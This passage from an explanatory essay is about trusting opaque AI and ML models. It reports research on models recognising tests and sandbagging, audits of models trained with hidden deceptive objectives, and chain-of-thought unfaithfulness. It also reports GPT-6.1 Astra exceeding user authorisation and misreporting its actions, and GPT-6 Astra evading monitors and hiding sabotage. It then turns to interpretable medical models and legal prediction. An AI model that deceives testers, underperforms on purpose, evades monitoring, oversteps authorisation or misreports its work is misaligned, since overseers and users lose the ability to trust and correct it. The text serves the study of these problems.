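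The formula for a clean record shows how much this could matter. After *n* clean tests, a tester can exclude failure rates above about 3/*n*. Now suppose that a model never fails when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *r* of them. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) tests are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the tester can exclude only rates above

3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

For 3,000 clean tests, this gives:

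| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in use that the record excludes |
|---|---|
| None | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | above 1 in 500 |
| 90% | above 1 in 100 |
| 99% | above about 1 in 10 |
| All | none |

This assumes that the model never classifies real use as a test. If it sometimes does, it will also behave well then, and the gap in behavior between tests and real use will be smaller. For the tester, a model that classifies its situation as a test equally often in tests and in real use would therefore be as good as one that never does.

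Current models cannot yet reliably tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. On the scale used for the X-ray networks, where guessing gets 0.5, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

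Within each company's series, the newest model did best. OpenAI's models, for instance, scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, from oldest to newest. In 2025, Needham and co-authors found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 when the model acted as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with software tools. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

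Li and colleagues measured whether models can identify a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, so none of these scores is the *r* in the formula. Remarks that models make while working give some idea of how often they consider it unprompted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which Apollo Research looked for scheming. Anthropic's report on a later model, Sonnet 4.5, found that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. These figures are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and its written reasoning may omit what influenced its answer.

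Researchers can also look inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on their internal numbers. In every model, the probe could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. The paper also notes that developers measure evaluation awareness differently in their own reports, which makes it hard to compare models across companies.

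Li and colleagues cite experiments that give better evidence that models use the information that they are being tested. Several teams strengthened or weakened the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. It could change in either direction. A model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. It might also perform below its ability on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't correct the result by adding a safety margin, because the direction of the error is uncertain.

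### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

If a model may behave differently in tests than in real use, auditors can look for other evidence, such as its training data or internal calculations. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this works by planting a secret in a model and asking people to find it.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the experiment. During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers. The researchers taught a version of Claude that reward models have 52 quirks, all of them invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They also trained it to aim for high scores instead of what users wanted, and to hide this aim when questioned.

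Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies as an ordinary customer can, failed despite a lot of effort.

This is evidence that looking beyond a model's outputs can reveal what questioning misses. But it comes from one model and four teams, and the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which they needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which could repeat it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals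 and for searching its training data were both key to solving it. Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing the agents, so the agents may do less well on other puzzles.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with a freely available model. Simple questioning methods again failed to reveal the objective. They found a signal inside the network that was active when the model exploited one of the quirks, but they don't know whether auditors would have understood its significance.

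A much larger test gives less support to inspecting a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, in each of 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading internals did worse than the best tools for questioning from outside, and some tools found good evidence that the investigator failed to use.

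This doesn't quite contradict the first audit. None of the investigator's tools could search the training data, and searching that data may have helped the successful human teams most. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to say which of five models were underperforming on purpose. They classified only one correctly at first and two on a second attempt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an AI agent examined three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two harmless ones, and classified all five correctly within two hours.

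Guessing by coin toss would classify all five models correctly once in 32 tries. The auditor's success is stronger evidence than those odds suggest, because he found explicit examples of sabotage. But the three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the AI agent working alone still identified only one of them. A model that sabotages real work but behaves well whenever it detects an auditor might have passed. Treutlein and colleagues say that future work should test saboteurs that can recognise an audit.

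Developers want to use audits to support claims about new models, which may or may not have hidden objectives. Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors search for a hidden objective and fail, this gives "some assurance". How much assurance depends on how often auditors find a hidden objective when one exists. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has one, and its auditors would find it 58% of the time and never accuse a harmless model. If they find nothing, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. That is a useful reduction, but a hospital wouldn't accept a test that missed 42% of heart attacks. The calculation also assumes that an accidental objective would be as easy to find as the planted ones.

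### Realistic tests, monitoring and predictors without goals

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. If a model answers one question at a time, they can also run it silently on real questions, as the hospital did with its patients. The model then receives exactly what it would receive in use, so it can't distinguish the test from real use. This doesn't work for agents, because each step depends on the results of the last. Someone has to simulate those results, and the model may recognise the simulation.

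Tests built from real conversations can still look like tests to a model. Li and colleagues found that models of every family rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real conversations with other models. Which model had taken part in a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none because all the conversations were real. The difference remained even after they replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation with new ones from the model under test. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test, which is difficult for a developer whose first model has no users yet.

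Monitoring a system in use avoids the problem of it recognising a test, because monitoring records the behaviour people want to know about. Researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring them on the road. OpenAI's monitoring worked similarly during a training run on 20 September 2026, when an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

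That may be fast enough if the harm is slow or reversible. It would be much too slow for a car at full speed, and a patient the hospital wrongly sent home may die before anyone reviews the decision. Like the camera in the vault, monitors can report only what their sensors record.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose avoiding the problem by building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain the data it receives and answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. It could also estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

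A system with no goals has no motive to deceive its testers, which removes the most worrying reason it might behave differently in tests and in real use, but not every reason. Volkswagen's software had no goals and still behaved differently in tests, and the human simulator gives false answers because its training rewarded answers that people would believe. Bengio and co-authors want their system to treat what people say as evidence to explain, not as something to imitate. That is the right aim, but a developer would still need a way to check that training had achieved it, which is the difficulty Christiano and colleagues identified. The system's estimates of harm would also need to be accurate for rare disasters, where there are few past cases to test them on.

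Christiano and colleagues agree that the problem they raise could be avoided by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans. But they worry that such systems may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build them anyway.

Interpretability research develops methods for working out what a network's internal calculations represent. Neel Nanda, who leads such research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that these methods won't reliably show whether a model is deceptive, although many researchers hope they eventually will. The methods make errors and leave part of the network unexplained, so failing to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. Nanda doesn't think testing the model from outside would be reliable enough either, and recommends using both among several layers of defence.

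The audits so far fit his view. Internal evidence helped in some, but in the largest, which covered 56 models, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs even with its best tool. An internal and an external check may sometimes miss the same model, much as separately written versions of a program fail on the same inputs. But they seem less likely to fail together than two sets of test questions, since a model might recognise both.

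### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

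OpenAI therefore held the model back even though it had become better at finishing its work. The model's inaccurate reports make it especially hard to rely on, because a user who gives an agent a long task often has only the agent's own account of what it did, and checking that account may take as long as doing the task.

OpenAI could act on these results even if the model sometimes recognised tests. Failures in a test are good evidence that the model would also fail in use, unless it behaved badly *because* it thought it was in a simulation. A clean result would have been weaker evidence, since a model that recognised the tests could also have passed them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further. If a later version passes the tests that this one failed, OpenAI will have to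 find out whether it has become more reliable or only better at recognising those tests.

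## What explanations add and how far they can be believed

Test results can leave a lot uncertain, so people who have to rely on a model also want to know why it gives its answers. The main argument for explanations is that a model can be right about past cases for reasons that will make it wrong about future ones, and its accuracy figure doesn't show this. Someone who can see the reasons may notice the problem before anyone gets hurt. The standard example is the pneumonia case, in which asthmatics seemed to be at low risk because hospitals had given them extra care.

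### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The team still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

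The reason came from another, less accurate model whose rules people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors, when asked, thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics received more intensive care, and they probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and came in earlier.

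The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned this pattern, since they had trained on the same data, but nobody saw it in the networks themselves. The team knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

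Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, which recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained several models on 9,847 of the patients and tested the models on the other 4,352.

| Model | Score | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost (a "boosting" method) | 0.849 | No |
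| Additive model | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with pairs of facts | 0.858 | Yes |

The two additive models, which are readable in a way explained below, did best, but only by a small margin. According to Caruana, the new model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. It gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as well, and Caruana's later account adds heart disease. The rule-based model had not learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns, but he believes the old networks had. If so, a team that fixed only the asthma problem could have sent home heart patients who then died.

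More testing on the same kind of records would not have exposed any of this. The asthmatics in the test set had also received urgent care, so predictions of low risk for them were correct. Suppose 8% of asthmatics in the records died, and 25% would have died if sent home. A model that predicted 8% would look perfectly calibrated, even if the hospital checked asthmatics separately, as it did with its diabetic patients. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) likewise argues that the model was highly accurate on the test set but would probably have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated asthmatic. A clinical trial could have revealed the error, but possibly only by sending some asthmatics home.

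### How to read an additive model

The simpler of the two additive models has this form:

g(E[*y*]) = *b* + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives, so E[*y*] is her probability of dying, *p*. The function g converts this probability into log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are her score. Each *x*ⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as her age, and *f*ⱼ is a curve that gives the number of points this fact adds to or subtracts from her score. The constant *b* is the starting score. The curves can bend, unlike in logistic regression, where each must be a straight line.

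The age term subtracts about 0.27 from the score for people under 50. After 50 it rises, slowly at first, and reaches zero at about 70. It is +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and then stays roughly level.

If the starting risk is 10%, the starting score is about −2.20. When all the other facts about a patient cancel out, a 40-year-old has a score of −2.47, which is a 7.8% risk of dying, and an 86-year-old has a score of −1.85, which is a 13.6% risk.

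The more accurate version adds terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. It uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and a person can read each one as a coloured chart.

A doctor can see without statistics that the asthma term lowers the risk score, and can then have the term deleted or redrawn. But she can't learn the right value from the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates an edit that gives asthmatics an average risk. This is safer than a low one but probably still too low, because asthmatics would be in more danger than average without special care. The records can't show how much more, because so few asthmatics went without that care. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data doesn't solve the problem either, because the model could partly reconstruct it from related facts such as wheezing.

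Other terms revealed oddities in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero. Patients with no result for a kidney-related blood test had a lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the blood-test order in the invented chest-pain example.

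Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is for. An insurer that wants to predict how many patients will die under normal care should keep the term, as Caruana points out, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin concludes from cases like this that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple and complicated methods usually do about equally well.

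Her rival to COMPAS is short enough to give in full. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A computer found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

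share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard, and Rudin admits that building interpretable models often takes more computing and expertise than training a black box.

She also argues that being able to read a model can make it more accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results, where they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had recorded it.

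The evidence from hospitals partly supports her. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using nearly 4,000 facts about each of 195,901 patients. Their readable model scored 0.7833 on later patients, compared with 0.7835 for the best black box.

On other data the gap is large. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) compares a neural network with a generalised linear model, a relative of logistic regression, for predicting asthma attacks among children in coastal Virginia. Given the same facts, the linear model explained 58% less of the variation and its average error was 44% larger. But linear models are among the simplest readable models, so this result doesn't show how much accuracy a more flexible readable model would lose. The researchers treat the network as a guide for building simpler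 models.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition, though she thinks developers can make even those networks partly interpretable. Nobody has an interpretable model that can converse like ChatGPT. The AI hurricane model now outperforms the physical models that forecasters understand better.

Simple models also become unreadable when they get big enough. Ferrario and Loi (*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, 2022) doubt that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is any more interpretable than other models. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the few that mattered most for a given patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top terms were 40 past hospital stays and 19 in the last year.

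Rudin suggests that lawmakers could forbid a black box for some high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This is hard to object to, because it would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a measured difference in accuracy for each case. London's complaint that a preference for simpler models leads to deaths applies only where the interpretable model is meaningfully less accurate.

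### Explaining a black box afterwards

When no readable model is good enough, developers use post hoc methods to explain an opaque one. Suppose an opaque model estimates that a woman with chest pain has a 60% risk of a heart attack.

One kind of method, local approximation, of which LIME is the best-known version, makes thousands of slightly altered copies of her record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies most like the original. The sum describes how the model behaves for patients similar to her, and may be quite wrong about how it behaves for others.

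Feature attribution divides a prediction among the facts the model used. The usual method, SHAP, borrows a formula from game theory for sharing out winnings. Suppose a model's average prediction is 10%. For one patient, the prediction would be 30% with only her heart tracing known, 20% with only her blood test known, and 60% with both. If the tracing comes first, it adds 20 points and the blood test adds 30. If the blood test comes first, it adds 10 and the tracing adds 40. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the tracing gets 30 points and the blood test 20. These add up to the 50 points to be explained, but they don't show that 20 of those points arise only when both results are known.

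The saliency maps from the COVID-19 research are another post hoc method. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would reverse the decision, such as "if you had $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual. But many such changes may exist, and one of them reveals little about how the model treats the rest of the application.

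Rudin objects that no such explanation can be completely faithful, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produces them. For example, age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so a rule based on race could imitate a model that uses age and criminal history but never race.

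She thinks this happened when journalists at ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. They had fitted their own simple model to its scores, and that model used race, but this doesn't show that COMPAS does.

Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map explaining "transverse flute".

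It is hard to measure how faithful an explanation is because there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with (Schuster and Boge, 2025, *How can we trust opaque systems?*), so researchers use indirect tests. They can delete the facts an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes more than when they delete others. They can also damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and co-authors replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and found that some kinds of saliency map hardly changed, which means those maps can't show what a network learned.

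A third test is to plant a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. In 2020, Dylan Slack and co-authors built a model that judged defendants by race. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, which often look unlike those of any real person. The model detected such records, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests, and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations often pointed to an irrelevant fact instead of race. In 2022, Adebayo and another group of co-authors planted shortcuts in image networks. Post hoc methods did little to reveal them to people who didn't already know what to look for, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur.

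This makes finding the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays look somewhat lucky, since letters are easy to see once a map highlights them. DeGrave and colleagues also used the map only to suggest what to test, which is probably the best role for a post hoc explanation.

Schuster and Boge propose trusting an explanation more when several different methods produce it. They add that the methods could all agree and still be wrong, so each must first give consistent explanations for closely related cases. That is reasonable, but LIME and SHAP both rely on altered records, and both gave misleading explanations of Slack's model. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between methods that work differently, just as agreement between programs is weaker evidence when they fail on the same inputs.

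### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many large language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems more promising than a post hoc explanation because it comes first and the model's later words depend on it. A person or an automated monitor can check it for signs of bad reasoning, but it may omit what decided the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Young (2026) describes their experiment in *Lie to Me* and repeats a version of it. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. In Young's version, one hint is that a Stanford professor favours that answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the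 written reasoning mentions the hint.

In the Anthropic experiment, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Further training that rewarded correct-looking answers increased the models' use of hints, but this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

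Young tested 12 openly available models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic experiment and about 75% in Young's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used another test and got 59% for the same model, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Models trained to reason therefore acknowledge such influences more often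 than older ones, but no single figure for how often a model's reasoning is faithful holds across tests.

An explanation that mentions no improper cue is more reassuring when the model's explanations usually mention the cues that affect its answers. Suppose an improper cue decides 20 of every 100 answers, and the explanations never mention a cue that had no effect. If they mention 70% of the cues that did, 86 answers come with no mention of a cue. A cue decided 6 of those, so finding no mention lowers the chance of an improper influence from 20% to 7%. If they mention only 25%, a cue decided 15 of the 95 answers with no mention, and the chance falls only to 16%.

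Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero.

Developers monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In its other tests, Astra was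 less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of its work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

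### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves decisions. In several experiments, explanations made people accept a system's answers more often without making them better at rejecting the wrong ones. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and co-authors found that explanations made people more likely to agree with a system whether it was right or wrong, in tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission questions.

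Sarah Jabbour and co-authors ran a similar test in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who had to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Working alone, they got 73% of the diagnoses right. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it came with highlighted X-ray images as explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The highlights could show that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image, but most clinicians don't seem to have used them to spot this.

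Readable models have this problem too. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model calculated its prices were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These results count against relying on a busy doctor to find errors by reading an explanation. They apply much less to the pneumonia case, where the model's developers read it, had plenty of time, and could ask doctors about anything odd.

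Higher acceptance can also be good. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, answer London by pointing out that a model's accuracy helps patients only if clinicians use it well. If clinicians distrust black boxes and ignore them, a less accurate model they understand might save more lives.

Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time on her own would follow a 95% accurate black box in half of her cases, but a 92% accurate readable model in 90% of them. If her choice to follow a model doesn't depend on whether it is right, she ends up right 87.5% of the time with the black box and 90.8% with the readable model. These numbers are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues offer an argument, not a measurement. The same arithmetic explains Jabbour's result. Following a model more often helps when it is better than the doctor and hurts when it is worse,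 so someone has to test which it is.

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They doubt that explanations can justify a doctor in trusting a system in this sense, but think explanations may justify the public in trusting the doctor and the system together. A patient has good reason to trust the pair only if the doctor doesn't trust the system completely.

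### Two objections to asking for explanations

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other ends, such as knowing that a model's outputs are justified or that it doesn't discriminate. Since there are other ways to pursue these ends, she thinks the "black box problem" is less important than most people assume.

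Krishnan is right that "interpretability" is vague, and even Rudin says that no single definition can fit every field. It is better to ask for something specific, such as being able to see whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk. Krishnan is also often right that other methods can do the job of an explanation. A hospital that wants to know whether its model misses more heart attacks in women than in men should count the misses, and no explanation would answer the question as well. But her argument depends on those other methods working. In the pneumonia case, the obvious one was to check predictions against outcomes, which would not have revealed the problem with asthma because the outcomes agreed with the model.

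Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, raise a problem for scientists who explain an accurate model to learn about the world. Tests of reliability compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. Neither kind of test compares how the model works with how the real process works. So even if the model's predictions were always right and the explanation were perfectly faithful to the model, a scientist couldn't conclude that the world works as the explanation describes.

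The pneumonia model is a clear example, although Oh and Jin don't use it. The model was accurate, and because it is additive, it needs no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Yet a reader who concluded from it that asthma protects the lungs would be badly wrong. Caruana and colleagues warn against this mistake and say that their graphs show correlations, not causes.

Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if it fits prior theory or someone can test it. They also agree with reliabilists that accuracy can be enough to justify believing a prediction. Their argument therefore does not challenge a weather forecaster's reliance on an accurate model, but it matters to a hospital deciding whom to admit. The hospital needs to know what will happen if it treats a patient differently, and it cannot learn that from the model's accuracy or from a faithful account of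 how the model works.

The doctors recognised the asthma term as dangerous because they already knew that asthma is a serious condition and how hospitals treat it. If the model had rated an obscure blood protein as protective, they might have accepted it. People can spot a bad reason in an explanation only if they know enough about the subject. Explanations therefore help more in medicine, where people know something about causes, than in fields where they know almost nothing.

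### What more testing could not do

Explanations are most valuable when the records are misleading, as in the asthma case, where a larger test would only have made people more confident in a dangerous prediction. They are a poor way to find out how often a model is wrong, because counting its errors is more direct and harder to manipulate.

Explanations also help testers decide what to test. In principle, the pneumonia team could have switched asthma on and off in each patient's record and watched the neural network's output. Each record had only 46 facts, so they could have tried every one. A record with 4,000 facts has about 8 million pairs to try, and an X-ray has no list of facts at all. Searching the training data and the network's internals seems to have helped auditors find a model's hidden objective by showing them where to look.

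Explanations also help people combine a prediction with information the model doesn't use. Rudin points out that COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who assumes the score includes the crime's seriousness will give that seriousness too little weight. If the score did include it and she added her own adjustment, she would count it twice. She can't tell from COMPAS's accuracy rate whether the score includes it.

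The same problem arises with a wrong entry in one person's file. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants have at least one error in their survey (1 − 0.99^130). A validation study can measure how much such errors lower overall accuracy, but it can't identify the error in a particular defendant's file. If he could see that his score was based on five previous arrests when he has had two, he might spot the error and have something specific to contest.

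## Law as prediction, and whether a predictor could decide cases

One influential theory of law holds that "the law" just means a forecast of what courts will do. If so, a sufficiently accurate model could tell people what the law is without giving reasons, and it isn't obvious why such a model shouldn't decide cases too. A defendant who contests his risk score assumes that a court needs more than a correct forecast, and the theory puts that assumption in doubt.

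### Holmes's bad man

In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued that the object of legal study is prediction. People pay lawyers, he said, because courts command the power of the state and people want to know in advance when courts will use it. Lawyers base their predictions on statutes and past cases, and a good lawyer knows which facts matter. She doesn't mention that her client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because she foresees that the court will rule the same way whatever he wore.

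To separate law from morality, Holmes asked his listeners to look at law as a bad man would. This man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, and has no interest in theories about reason and justice. Holmes largely agreed with him, and said that by "the law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

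He applied this to rights and duties as well. A legal duty, on his account, is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or failing to do a certain thing. The duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. The bad man also sees no difference between a $100 fine and a $100 tax on the same act, unless the law attaches some further consequence to one of them.

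Holmes was thinking of a lawyer with a library, but his definition doesn't require one. It seems to support this argument:

1. The law on a question is what a correct prediction of the court's decision would state.
2. A certain model predicts those decisions accurately.
3. So the model's outputs usually state the law.

If law is prediction, the model would need no reasons, because a prediction is true or false however it was reached. Premise 3 of the general argument for relying on opaque models, that a decision needs only a correct answer, would then hold for every question of law.

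Holmes's view of law as prediction is more plausible if he means correct predictions, so that the law is what the courts will in fact do. Stiglitz (2026) points out in *The Predictable Court* that if the law is merely what people predict, poor predictions leave it with little meaning. Two lawyers who predicted different rulings would each have their own law, and a company could change the law by releasing a better model, without any court doing anything.

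### Predicting the Supreme Court

Most research on predicting court decisions is about the US Supreme Court, where nine justices vote to affirm or reverse a lower court's decision. In one of the earlier attempts that Stiglitz reviews, Theodore Ruger and co-authors compared a simple algorithm's predictions for the term that began in 2002 with those of 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The algorithm used six facts about each case, such as which court it came from and what kind of party had appealed, and predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The experts, each predicting only cases in their own field, were right 59% of the time, or 66% when the researchers combined their answers by majority vote.

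In 2017 Daniel Martin Katz and co-authors tested a more general method on U.S. Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015. Their model combined many decision trees and predicted each term's decisions after training only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted about 70% of case outcomes and 72% of the justices' individual votes.

Stiglitz instead further trained a large language model, Llama 3.1, on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, he gave the model information from the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, in which the justices question both sides. He then tested it on cases from the 2024 term.

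| Method, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd on a prediction website | 80% | 76% |
| Katz's method, retrained | 68% | 75% |
| Ruger's method, adapted | 68% | 72% |
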